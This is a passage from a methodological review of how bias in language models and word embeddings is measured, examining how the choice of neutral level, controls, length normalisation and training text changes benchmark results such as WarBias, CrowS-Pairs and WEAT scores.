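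Excluding refusals from the score distorts it when the model refuses selectively. For example, a model might prefer the stereotyped choice in 75 of 100 questions, while a safety filter blocks 50 of those 75 answers. The remaining answers split 25 to 25, so the score is 50% even though the model's underlying preference is unchanged.

Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, address this by estimating how often a model gives a valid answer separately from what it answers when it does. Their test is closer to the original psychological test than the word lists are. The model sorts a word such as "salary" into one of two pairings. In one half of the test, the pairings are "Male + Career" and "Female + Family". The other half reverses them to "Male + Family" and "Female + Career". The right answer is the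 pairing that contains the word's category. The score is the share of right answers in the stereotyped half minus the share in the reversed half.

Each half has 80 words. If a model sorted every word correctly but refused 10 words in the reversed half, counting refusals as errors would give it a score of 1 − 70/80 = 0.125. That would exceed the highest score in the study, 0.086 for Claude Sonnet 4 on gender and career. On the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.017, and GPT-5 scored 0.004 with an interval that included zero.

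In this study the separation made little difference, because all three models gave valid answers more than 98% of the time. Cohen and Kincaid also checked for selective refusal and found no sign that refusals differed between the stereotyped and reversed halves. They don't treat GPT-5's result as proof of neutrality. A model that follows the sorting rule perfectly scores 0 whatever associations it has. In the original test, people reveal their associations largely by slowing down, and this version doesn't measure time. A small model may also score 0, because it is too bad at the task.

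### Two strong associations or none

A zero on WEAT, the test on word vectors, is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that WEAT measures only the difference between two groups. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) breaks the result into the usual effect size, a separate effect size for each target list, and the underlying average cosines. Each of the two target lists can lean significantly towards one attribute, the other or neither, so there are nine possible patterns.

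Two of their results have overall effect sizes near zero. In CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that matches images with text, the overall score for men and women with career and family was 0.29, which was not significant. But the model linked both men and women strongly with career, with separate effect sizes of 1.25 and 1.09. The overall score isn't the difference between these two figures, because each calculation divides by a different spread. In word vectors trained on books from the 1960s, the overall score for mathematics and arts with male and female words was 0.07, and neither subject had a significant link with either gender.

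A model may lack an association because it learned little about the words being tested. In the web-text vectors that Caliskan and colleagues used, African American names had average cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with every list of pleasant and unpleasant words. Wolfe and colleagues suspect that the names were too rare in the training text for the vectors to capture much about them.

### How far accidents and rewording move a score

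Even a model with no preference will seldom score exactly 50%. If the pairs are independent, 95% of the time its score would be between about 47.5% and 52.5% on the 1,508 pairs of CrowS-Pairs, and between 37% and 63% on the 60 pairs about disability. BERT's score of 61.7% for disability is therefore compatible with no preference, but its 60.5% for the full set is not. A score of 50% on 60 pairs could also come from a model with a real preference of 60%. Pairs that share templates, names or claims, as in WinoQueer-NL, aren't independent, so the uncertainty there is larger than it would be for the same number of independent pairs.

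These ranges cover the choice of sentences but not how a model reacts to wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and paraphrased a single sentence, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference was not significant, so the 14.9% alone isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

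Yang and colleagues propose using paraphrases as a noise level for any test that changes one detail. Paraphrases that change more of the text also change more answers. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether patients could manage at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens altered 6% of its answers, and those that changed 60% altered 14%. They therefore have a language model reword each text until it has changed about the same share of tokens as the gender swap did.

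*MedPerturb*, a 2025 study, found that medical advice from language models was sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. A reanalysis compared these effects with the effect of paraphrasing, and only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect. All five involved exaggerated, colourful language and the smaller of two Llama models, and none involved gender. Asking the same question repeatedly would have been too weak a control, because 14 of 24 combinations of change, task and model exceeded the variation between repeated answers, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

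The method can detect a strong effect. Swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers when the question was whether the patient was male. A weak effect is harder to detect with only 100 patient descriptions, and paraphrases may slightly change the medical meaning, which would make the noise level too high. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as "indistinguishable from paraphrasing", not as proof that gender has no effect.

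Most of these tests also compare only the size of changes, not their direction. Suppose paraphrases shift a model's log-odds by 2, −2, 2 and −2, while changing a man to a woman shifts them by −1 every time. The gender swap looks like noise because its average size is 1, compared with 2 for the paraphrases. But the paraphrase shifts average out to 0, while the gender swap consistently lowers the log-odds.

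Yang and colleagues found such an effect when they had Qwen3-32B classify 4,472 short biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. The log-odds were usually so far from zero that this shift rarely changed the answer, and gender swaps changed answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. Someone who saw only the answers could have called the model practically unbiased.

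## How much do conclusions change with the neutral level?

To test how much the neutral level affects conclusions, a study would ideally score the same sentences with the same models several times, changing only that level. Few studies do exactly that. WarBias, Makovska and colleagues' benchmark on veterans and displaced people, comes closest. It reports the preference rates of six models under four scoring methods.

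### WarBias under four scoring methods

WarBias has 598 items about veterans and 409 about displaced people, each in Ukrainian and in English translation. Each item has three sentences about the same group: a stereotype, a counter-stereotype and an unrelated sentence, often about tea or the weather forecast. The preference rate uses only the stereotype and the counter-stereotype.

The stereotypes are blunt ("All veterans have PTSD"), while the counter-stereotypes tend to explain that people differ, which takes more words. In Ukrainian, the counter-stereotypes average 13.7 words and the stereotypes 10.3. Summed log-probabilities therefore favour the stereotype even before the group mentioned has any effect.

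Dividing by length doesn't fix this. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how training examples affect a model's behaviour, notes that the division replaces a bias towards short sentences with one that depends on how the tokeniser splits words. In WarBias the averages favour the longer sentence, probably because a sentence's later words are easier to predict than its first ones.

Suppose a stereotypical sentence has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −40, and its counter-stereotypical version has 14 tokens and a log-probability of −49. The summed log-probabilities favour the stereotype by 9, but the averages per token, −4.0 and −3.5, favour the counter-stereotype. If the same two sentences rewritten about "people" score −38 and −45, the neutral level for the pair is 7, and the sum favours the stereotype by 2 after subtracting it. If they score −38 and −50, the neutral level is 12, and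 the adjusted sum favours the counter-stereotype by 3.

The table gives the real preference rates for displaced people in Ukrainian. Lapa and MamayLM are Ukrainian adaptations of Google's Gemma 3.

| Model | Summed | Per token | Per byte | Summed, with "people" as control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 43.5% | 33.8% | 68.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 24.6% | 13.6% | 36.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.8% | 45.0% | 36.4% | 73.9% |
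| Lapa-12B | 87.5% | 59.1% | 43.7% | 58.4% |
| MamayLM-12B | 87.5% | 35.1% | 25.4% | 72.3% |
| MamayLM-27B | 87.1% | 26.9% | 14.2% | 52.1% |

Only comparing the first and last columns isolates the effect of the control, because both use summed log-probabilities. The middle columns have no control and treat length differently, so any difference between them and the last column could reflect either change or both.

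With two groups and two languages, each method gives 24 rates. All 24 are above 50% with summed scores (78 to 94%) and below 50% with per-byte scores (13 to 49%). With per-token scores, they range from 15 to 63%, and the only two above 50% are for Lapa-12B in Ukrainian. Lapa generated the Ukrainian sentences, and Makovska and colleagues later revised 284 counter-stereotypes but only 27 stereotypes. The stereotypes are therefore closer to Lapa's original wording, which may be why it gives them higher scores.

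With the control, the rates range from 36 to 74%. Seven of the 24 fall below 50%, which reverses the direction of the result. Only ten have an interval that excludes 50%, seven toward the stereotype and three against it. The other fourteen are compatible with no preference, although they seemed to show a very strong preference for stereotypes without the control.

Rankings can change just as much. For displaced people in Ukrainian, Gemma-3-12B has the lowest summed rate of the six models but the highest rate with the control. The rank correlation between the two sets of rates is −0.38. For veterans in Ukrainian it is 0.77, so the control sometimes leaves the order mostly intact. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six models.

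Makovska and colleagues' main finding, that models prefer stereotypes in Ukrainian but are mostly balanced in English, also depends on the control. For displaced people, the summed rates average 89% in both languages, so a difference appears only with the control, when the averages are 60% in Ukrainian and 55% in English. Individual models differ far more between languages. With the control, Llama-3.1-8B scores 36.1% in Ukrainian and 68.6% in English, although its summed rates are 90.6% and 92.1%.

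The preference rate, which counts pairs, and the average of the corrected differences can lead to different conclusions even under the same control. The average has a neutral level of 0, and its interval excludes 0 in 13 of the 24 cases, three more than for the preference rate. One of the three is MamayLM-27B on veterans in Ukrainian. Its preference rate of 56.3% is compatible with balance, but its average difference is 0.65 in favour of the stereotype, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.24.

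### Weak points of the WarBias control

The corrected rates are more believable than the raw ones, since length should not decide whether a model is biased, but 50% on the corrected scale isn't necessarily the true point of no bias. Makovska and colleagues use only one neutral noun in each language, so their results don't show how much the rates would change with "someone" or "citizens". Human reviewers had not yet checked the controls or the machine-translated English sentences.

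The rules that produce the controls change only the group noun, which leaves some controls far from neutral. For example, "Women veterans have no real combat experience" becomes "Women have no real combat experience". This is a common belief about women and probably a likely sentence, so subtracting it makes the stereotype about women veterans look weaker. Similarly, "veterans with war-related disabilities" becomes "people with war-related disabilities", many of whom are veterans. "Veterans served mainly for money and benefits" becomes the odd "People served mainly for money and benefits", whose low probability makes the stereotype look stronger, but this error doesn't necessarily cancel the others.

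The benchmark's multiple-choice questions provide a rough check because they need no control for length. Each question asks which of two people did something, such as damaging a rented flat, and a third of the questions are ambiguous because they leave out the information needed to tell. When Makovska and colleagues removed the "not enough information" option from the ambiguous questions, all six models chose the person who fits the stereotype in fewer than half of the Ukrainian questions about veterans. Gemma-3-12B did so in 40.9% of them, although its corrected preference rate for veterans was 65.3%. These two results point in opposite directions but don't strictly conflict, since the questions cover only 40 of the 120 stereotypes and compare a veteran with a specific civilian rather than with people in general.

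The neutral level also determines whether an attempt to reduce bias counts as a success. Makovska and colleagues used two methods to train the six models to unlearn the stereotypes, then tested them on stereotypes left out of the training. The corrected preference rate fell in 46 of 48 trials, but according to their figures, it ended closer to 50% in only 13. For Gemma-3-12B on veterans in Ukrainian, one method lowered the rate from 77.5% to 26.6%, which brought it only 4.1 points closer to 50%. This could count as a success if the goal is fewer stereotypes, but not if the goal is no preference, because the model still has a strong preference, now in the opposite direction.

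### Comparisons that survive a change of control

Some conclusions can't change with the control. Let ℓ(*g*, *x*) be the log-probability of sentence *x* when it names group *g*, and let *c*(*x*) be the log-probability of the control for that sentence. The score of group *g* is ℓ(*g*, *x*) − *c*(*x*). For two groups *g* and *h* in the same sentence with the same control,

$$[\ell(g,x)-c(x)]-[\ell(h,x)-c(x)] = \ell(g,x)-\ell(h,x)$$

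The control cancels out of the difference between two groups' scores. Suppose "Veterans distrust officials" has a log-probability of −30 and "Students distrust officials" has −32. If the control is "People distrust officials" at −31, veterans score 1 and students −1. If the control is "Adults distrust officials" at −28, veterans score −2 and students −4. The veterans' score changes sign but is still 2 above the students'. The variance across any number of groups also stays the same, because changing the control shifts all of their scores by the same amount.

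This guarantee holds only when the same sentence is used for both groups, and WarBias uses different stereotypes for veterans and displaced people. Adding the control to WarBias changes which group has the higher preference rate in 4 of 12 combinations of model and language. For example, Qwen3-8B in English has a higher summed rate for displaced people (92.7%) than for veterans (79.3%), but a lower corrected rate (40.7% compared with 51.4%).

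The guarantee also covers differences between scores and the averages of those differences, but not preference rates. For example, a model tested on three stereotypes might have raw preferences for the stereotype over its counterpart of 3, 3 and 0.5 for veterans, and 1, 1 and 1 for students. If its preference is 0.75 in each pair when the sentences are about "people", the stereotype scores above neutral in 67% of pairs for veterans and 100% for students. If it is 2, the rates are 67% and 0%. The average gap between the groups is 1.17 in both cases, but the ranking by preference rate reverses.

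*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests 27 reward models, which rate answers so that a chat model can learn from the ratings. The scale of these ratings is arbitrary. The average size of the occupation bias was 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another, mostly because the models' ratings are in different units. The study therefore relies on measures that depend only on which of two texts gets the higher rating. A change of scale doesn't affect these measures, but a change of zero can. The reverse is true of a difference between two groups' scores.

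Dividing each group's probability by its own prior, as Kurita and colleagues do, breaks the first guarantee. Now let ℓ(*g*, *x*) be the log-probability of the group term in sentence *x*, and π(*g*) the logarithm of its prior. The difference between the groups becomes

$$[\ell(g,x)-\pi(g)]-[\ell(h,x)-\pi(h)] = \ell(g,x)-\ell(h,x)-[\pi(g)-\pi(h)]$$

The last bracket is zero only if both groups have the same prior. In the earlier "programmer" example, "he" was five times as likely as "she" with the occupation visible and eight times as likely with it hidden, so the corrected score favoured women. If a different template had made "he" only four times as likely with the occupation hidden, the score would have favoured men.

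Priors do move this much in practice, at least in older masked models. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, followed the ratio of "he" to "she" for 923 professions through five training runs of BERT that differed only in their random seed. They compared the raw ratio with the ratio corrected for a prior from a single template, counting a value of 1 as fair for both. The corrected ratios fluctuated much more in some runs than in others, and Tang and Jiang trace this to the prior. The raw ratios mostly lacked this difference between runs. Because the same prior corrects the ratios for all 923 professions, an unstable prior shifts them all at once, which is a good reason to estimate it from several templates.

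The raw ratios weren't stable either. The correlation between two runs' scores for the professions was typically only about 0.60. Over a stretch of training in which RoBERTa had almost stopped improving, the standard deviation of a profession's raw ratio was between 21% and 95% of its average. So some of the apparent effect of the neutral level in these models may be ordinary variation between copies of the same model.

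What each kind of correction can and can't change follows from the two formulas.

| Comparison | Groups share one control | Each group has its own prior |
|---|---|---|
| One group against the neutral level | Can change | Can change |
| Two groups in the same sentence | Stays the same | Can change |
| Two claims about the same group | Can change | Stays the same |
| The gap between two groups, compared across two claims | Stays the same | Stays the same |

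The right-hand column assumes that both claims use the same template and so have the same prior. The WarBias preference rate belongs in the third row of the left-hand column, which is why it changes so much with the neutral level. The comparison in the last row is the safest but the least informative, because it shows whether a model links "good at math" with boys more than it links "bad at math" with boys, but not whether it links either with boys at all.

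### Changing the normative reference

A new normative reference usually differs from one occupation to the next, so it doesn't cancel the way a shared control does. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, scored ten masked and related models against two references, with higher scores being better on both. The first score is the percentage of occupations for which a model gives each gender between 45% and 55%. The second is the percentage for which it matches national statistics on whether women, men or neither dominate the job.

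| Statistics from | Model | Equal shares | National statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | NB-BERT base | 18.6% | 36.5% |
| Norway | NB-BERT large | 11.4% | 40.9% |
| United Kingdom | BERT base | 18.1% | 35.3% |
| United Kingdom | BERT large | 13.7% | 40.4% |
| United States | BERT base | 17.3% | 43.3% |
| United States | BERT large | 12.5% | 48.9% |
| France | CamemBERT | 10.5% | 34.1% |
| France | BARThez | 6.5% | 37.1% |

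The best model differs between the two references in all four countries, but the scores are less impressive than this reversal suggests. RoBERTa large agreed with the British statistics on 34.6% of occupations, all of them dominated by women, and classified none as balanced. It apparently assigned every job to women. BERT base's agreement was less than one percentage point higher, so it is weak evidence of what the model learned about British jobs.

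In *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, Bas (2024) asked five OpenAI models to name the gender of someone described only by a job and a typical task. Here too, the model that came closest to the reference depended on which reference was used. GPT-4o came closest to equal shares and to people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, while GPT-3.5-turbo came closest to US labour statistics. All five were nearer to the statistics than to equal shares. However, the prompt allowed only "male" or "female", so a model could match equal shares only by being exactly undecided between the two. The ratings and the statistics also cover different lists of jobs (404 and 316), so the jobs changed along with the reference.

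Shrestha and Srinivasan found Llama-3.1-8B unbiased when the reference was equal shares but biased when it was the US workforce. The same was true of all five Llama and Qwen models they tested, while three BERT-family models were biased by both references. A model that splits every job evenly will always go from unbiased to biased when the reference moves away from equal shares, whereas a model that is far from both references will look biased either way.

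The reference matters less for stories, where it mainly affects conclusions about individual occupations. Chen and colleagues found that female characters made up more than 80% of the total in 35 of 106 occupations, while male characters did in only 5. The models therefore write too many women overall, whether the reference is equal shares or the US workforce.

### Changing what counts as a biased answer

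A test also needs a rule for classifying scores as biased or unbiased, and each rule has a neutral level built in. In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) compared eight such rules on the same stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. They trained older models from the BERT and GPT-2 families to predict whether one sentence follows from another, then gave them pairs such as "James is queer" and "James is a danger to children". The first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, so the right answer is always "neutral".

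One rule counts a case as biased if the model rates the claim as more likely to follow for a queer person than for a heterosexual one. Three others make no comparison and count a case as biased if the probability that the claim follows exceeds 25%, 50% or 75%. A case with probabilities of 3% for the queer person and 2% for the heterosexual one is biased only under the first rule, while a case with 80% and 85% is biased only under the other three. The first rule has a neutral level of 50%, as in other comparisons of pairs. The other three have a neutral level of 0%, because a model that always answers correctly never exceeds their thresholds.

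The eight rules form 28 pairs. Across eighteen versions of six models, one rule's scores accounted for more than half of the variation in the other's in only five pairs. In two of those five, the rules have nearly the same formula. The rule that compares two people was not closely related to any of the three thresholds.

Felkner and colleagues also compared the first rule with the usual preference rate based on token probabilities. Both have a neutral level of 50%, but 8 of 27 model versions are above it on one and below it on the other. All eight had been trained further in earlier work to reduce their bias. A version of GPT-2 Medium trained on tweets from the LGBTQ+ community scored 38.7% by token probabilities, which suggests that the training went past neutral, and 72.4% on the new test, which suggests that it failed. This is weaker evidence about the neutral level than the comparison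 of rules is, because the task also changed and every model had extra training for the new one.

Choices unrelated to the reference can cause similar reversals. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) applied several methods derived from WEAT to models from ELMo to BLOOM, placing the test words once in short templates and once in real Reddit comments. For European American and African American names tested with pleasant and unpleasant words, the paper reports opposite signs for the two kinds of context in 4 of 15 combinations of method and model. For Meta's OPT, one method gave −0.21 with templates and 0.45 with comments. The sign never changed in the test of flowers and insects. Correcting a programming error in an earlier study raised one score from 0.42 to 1.18, which is more than the difference at issue in many disputes over the right control.

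Rankings of current models also differ from one bias test to another. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten frontier models and compared the resulting rankings. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all tests rank the models identically and close to 0 if their rankings are unrelated. For the eight tests that could distinguish between the models, W was 0.07. Four other ways of selecting and scoring the tests gave no significant agreement either.

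One of the four variants replaced the distance from zero with the signed score. By distance, a model that favours women by 0.3 and one that favours men by 0.3 are equally biased, but by signed score they are at opposite ends of the ranking. According to the audit, signed scores can make tests seem to agree on which model is most biased when they agree only on which model favours women most. The lack of a shared ranking can't be attributed to neutral levels alone, because the tests also differ in task and subject. Some are also too noisy to rank models. For two of the eight, results from one half of the items were almost unrelated to results from the other half.

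## How does training text shift the neutral level?

Two models can have different neutral levels on the same test because they learned from different text. How often the text mentions a group affects how likely a model is to use that group's name, regardless of the sentence. The contexts of those mentions affect which ordinary words the model associates with the name.

Word frequency alone can have a large effect on the neutral level. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, counted 11.8 million uses of "he" and 3.5 million of "she" in the English Wikipedia of 2021. A model that learned only how common each word is in this text would make "he" 3.4 times as likely as "she" in every sentence, so every job would have a raw log ratio of 1.21. That would be the neutral level, and a job that scored 0 would lean towards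 women. If the text had used both pronouns equally often, the neutral level would be 0. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) also found more male than female terms in all the training corpora it compared, and the resulting models leaned male.

Subtracting the prior removes the effect of word frequency from model probabilities, and pointwise mutual information does the same for word counts. Word vectors are harder to correct because frequency affects where the words lie in the vector space.

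### Text with no associations

Valentini and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the words of Wikipedia at random. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes its context, so no word has a real link with women or men. They trained word vectors on five shuffled copies and scored each word by its average cosine similarity with eight female terms minus its average cosine similarity with eight male terms.

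More frequent words scored as more male in word vectors made with word2vec and GloVe, two common algorithms, although all the scores should have been close to 0. The effect was large for words that occur about 10,000 times or more. With GloVe, rare words scored as female. Scores based on pointwise mutual information showed no clear dependence on frequency, though they leaned slightly male throughout. For the word2vec and GloVe vectors, then, 0 is not the score of a word without associations, and common and rare words in the same model have different neutral levels.

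*Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) found that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words were more associated with men than with women, and called this direct evidence of a masculine default in everyday English. Such a default may well exist, but GloVe, one of the two algorithms used to produce the paper's vectors, makes frequent words look male even in shuffled text. Subtracting each word's score in a shuffled copy of the same corpus would show how much of the 77% remains.

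In a related experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*) left the word order intact and deleted random sentences that contained "he". This cut "he" from 11.8 million occurrences to 10,000, and "she" by only about 7%. The remaining sentences still used "he" in the same kinds of context, so its associations should not have changed.

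The effect depended on the algorithm. With word2vec, only frequent words moved towards "she". With fastText, all words moved towards "she", until all had female scores. With GloVe, frequent words moved towards "she" and rare ones towards "he", so that "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". Comparisons of "african" with "european" and of "rich" with "poor" showed much the same patterns.

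### Rare names and apparent prejudice

WEAT's double subtraction cancels any general lean towards one group, but not a frequency effect that differs between the two attribute lists. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found this in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*. They trained one word2vec model on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 tweets from that area, so the copies differed almost only in this later text. They then used WEAT to measure whether Black names were closer to unpleasant words than white names were.

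Areas with higher WEAT scores also had more anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test, with a coefficient of 0.23. When the analysis controlled for the share of names in the tweets that were Black names, the coefficient fell to 0.06, which is compatible with no relationship.

Rare names end up closer to unpleasant words, probably because people use positive words more often than negative ones and word vectors tend to place words of similar frequency close together. Suppose this effect puts white names 0.02 closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, and the rarer Black names 0.03 closer to unpleasant words. The difference is 0.05 even if nobody wrote anything hostile. In an area where both sets of names are equally common, the same attitudes would give 0. Twitter users mention fewer Black names where fewer Black people live, so the neutral level of WEAT varies from place to place.

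Areas where surveys found more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores, which had already given reason for doubt. The case for name frequency is less clear for residential segregation. Controlling for name frequency reduced that coefficient from −0.19 to −0.12, no more than ordinary controls such as poverty and education did.

### Everyday words on a race axis

If group-neutral words should score 0, researchers can check the zero by scoring many of them. Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus did this in *Whose Centre Holds?* (*Social Science Computer Review*, 2026), using a race axis built by subtracting the average vector of European names from that of sub-Saharan African names. Positive scores lie on the Black side and negative scores on the white side. *Anchoring race*, an earlier study led by Ohamadike, found that such names gave more stable axes than other kinds of race terms and matched human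 ratings best.

They then placed 180 everyday words on this axis in three existing models.

| Model | Algorithm | Training text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki-News | fastText | 16 billion tokens from Wikipedia, the web and news | −0.31 |
| South African news | word2vec | 1.3 million articles from 2018 to 2021 | −0.04 |
| Google News | word2vec | About 100 billion words, mostly US news | −0.04 |

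All three averages are on the white side, and they stayed there in each of 1,000 repeats with a random 80% of the names. For Wiki-News, the 95% interval was −0.33 to −0.29, and at least 99% of the words were on the white side whichever set of African names defined the axis. The South African model was less consistent, and its average was 0.00 when the African names were Nigerian.

The gap between models can change which side a word falls on when it is compared with the average everyday word. A word at −0.10 is on the white side of zero in every model. The average everyday word is at −0.31 in Wiki-News and −0.04 in Google News, so relative to that average, the same word is 0.21 towards the Black side in Wiki-News and 0.06 towards the white side in Google News.

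Ohamadike and colleagues had expected the opposite, with less skew in the general-purpose model than in the two news models. *Anchoring race* had described its Wikipedia model as "neutral, general-purpose". They interpret the skew as a sign that whiteness is the unmarked norm in the text, and suggest that Wiki-News is more skewed because its corpus is fairly small and most Wikipedia contributors are white. Corpus size is not a convincing explanation, because the South African corpus is almost certainly much smaller, yet its model has little skew.

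They also checked whether word frequency could explain the skew, and concluded that it explains only a small part. Frequency accounted for less than 17% of the variation between the everyday words, and its effect was strongest in Google News. When they used 189 rarer words instead, Wiki-News still leaned clearly white, the South African model was close to zero, and Google News leaned slightly Black for most sets of names.

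That conclusion may be too strong, because the 17% concerns differences between words, not their shared average. If African names are rarer than European ones and this moves every word towards the white side by 0.25, a regression on word frequency will include the 0.25 in its constant term. Valentini and colleagues saw a similar shift with fastText, where making "he" rarer moved words of every frequency towards "she". Wiki-News is the only one of the three models that uses fastText, and nearly all its words lie on one side. Training a fastText model on text where African and European names are equally frequent would help to separate the two explanations.

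The two ends of the axis also contribute unequally, which Ohamadike and colleagues call *overshoot*. They compared each word's position on the axis with its closeness to the African names alone and to the European names alone. Closeness to African names was the better predictor of position in all 1,000 repeats for Google News and in 59% of repeats for Wiki-News. For South African news, closeness to European names was the better predictor in every repeat.

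Much of this follows from how the axis works. Apart from scaling, a word's position is its closeness to African names minus its closeness to European names, so whichever of the two varies more has more influence on the position. If their standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.05 and they vary independently, the first accounts for 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 80% of the variance in position. In 87% of the comparisons, the end with more variation overshot. A word that scores below average in Google News may therefore be unusually far from African names without being especially close to European ones.

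### Which words should mark the centre?

The average everyday word could serve as a new neutral level, but only if people can agree on which words are neutral. Ohamadike and colleagues had GPT-5 suggest common words and removed those with plausible racial associations, including some occupations. Five people then rated the rest from 1 (clearly neutral) to 4 (clearly racial). Their agreement was −0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers kept words with an average rating of 2 or less.

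Agreement measures of this kind compare differences between words with differences between raters, so they can be close to zero when almost every word gets a low rating. Low agreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the raters saw race everywhere. But the ratings give little basis for choosing one word over another, and the choice affects the result. In Google News, the everyday words leaned slightly white, while lists of positive and negative words both leaned Black.

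Grammar can matter too, at least on a gender axis. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) scored about 100,000 English words and phrases in twelve models, from word2vec to a recent OpenAI embedding model. In all twelve, more abstract terms tended to be closer to the male end of the axis. The correlation between maleness and concreteness was modest, averaging −0.17, and for single words it hardly changed when they controlled for frequency.

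Their axis runs between pairs such as "man" and "woman", which fix its zero wherever the rest of the vocabulary lies. But to combine the models, they rescaled the scores within each model, which moves the zero to the vocabulary's average. On that scale, verbs averaged 0.18 standard deviations towards the male end, and nouns for physical things averaged 0.12 towards the female end. A word that scores 0 would therefore count as leaning male if those nouns set the neutral level, and as leaning female if the verbs did. The everyday words in the race study included many nouns for tools and places, and verbs might have given a different neutral level there too, although neither study tested this.

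### Experiments that change only the text

The three models in the race study differ in algorithm, size and text, so the gap between −0.31 and −0.04 can't be attributed to the text alone. In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) separated text from algorithm by training four kinds of word vectors on 520,798 articles from 47 liberal, neutral and conservative US news outlets. The table shows the WEAT scores for the association of gender with career and family words.

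| Method | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| Vectors designed to ignore frequency | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| BERT, trained further on the articles | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| BERT, averaged over each word's contexts | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

With word2vec, the sign of the score depends on the politics of the text, but these vectors are nearly useless. Their similarities barely correlated with human judgements of word similarity, probably because the corpus was too small. The frequency-agnostic vectors and the averaged BERT vectors matched those judgements far better. For these two methods, changing the text moved the score by at most 0.15, while changing the method on the same text moved it by 0.20 to 0.39. The averaged BERT vectors understate the effect of the text because they all come from a model already trained on the same large corpus.

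In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. On StereoSet, the preference rate was 61.0% for a model trained only on the Dolma collection and 61.9% for one trained only on DCLM, another large collection. The rate was higher, at 63.5%, for a model trained on a mixture of the two that was 75% DCLM.

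These differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, and their StereoSet rates had a standard deviation of 0.84 percentage points. The rates for the five Dolma and DCLM mixtures span 2.5 points, a range that five seeds could plausibly produce. Rates for individual types of bias vary even more between seeds. Removing any one source from Dolma raised the CrowS-Pairs rate for physical appearance, but that rate spanned 19.4 points across the ten seeds.

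There is better evidence that models learn specific links from the text. For each sentence pair, Yahia and colleagues measured whether the stereotyped or the opposite wording occurred more often with the group term in the model's training data than chance would predict. Pairs that leaned more strongly towards one wording in the text also did so in the model, even after they controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This relationship was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 in both models they examined.

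In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) edited training text and retrained two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model family. They measured bias with sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design," in which the model must identify whom "she" refers to. The bias score is the model's accuracy on stereotyped sentences minus its accuracy on the same sentences with the pronoun changed. They chose professions on which a model was biased, swapped the pronouns in every document that mentioned those professions, and repeated a short stretch of early training on the edited text.

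The swap reduced bias in both models, for male-dominated and female-dominated professions, compared with retraining on the original documents. This baseline is needed because even identical training runs gave slightly different results. The swap changes the contexts and frequency of "he" and "she". The change in context is probably the main cause of the reduction, since the model chooses between professions and never has to predict the pronoun.

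### What later tuning changes

Developers train chat models further on example conversations and on feedback about their answers. Yahia and colleagues found that this further training changes preferences for stereotypes only slightly. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, most of the rise in these preferences came in the first 7% of the initial training. They then compared three small models before and after the further training, using the average difference in log-probability per token between StereoSet's stereotyped sentences and their opposites. For professions, the difference grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. For race, it shrank slightly in all three.

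Tuning also did little to change the model's internal processing. Yahia and colleagues added noise to a model's representation of the group term, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, and then restored some of the original internal values. Values from the untuned model brought the preference back in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own values did, and vice versa. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective attempts to reduce bias have to start in the initial training.

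Stories written by chat models seem to contradict this. Gadhia and colleagues found that the final version of OLMo 3 had about three times the base model's odds of making a character female. Both results can be true, because StereoSet compares two claims about the same group. If tuning made "girls" more likely in every context, the rise would cancel out of the comparison. StereoSet therefore can't detect a general shift towards one group, which is the kind that moves the neutral level for group terms.

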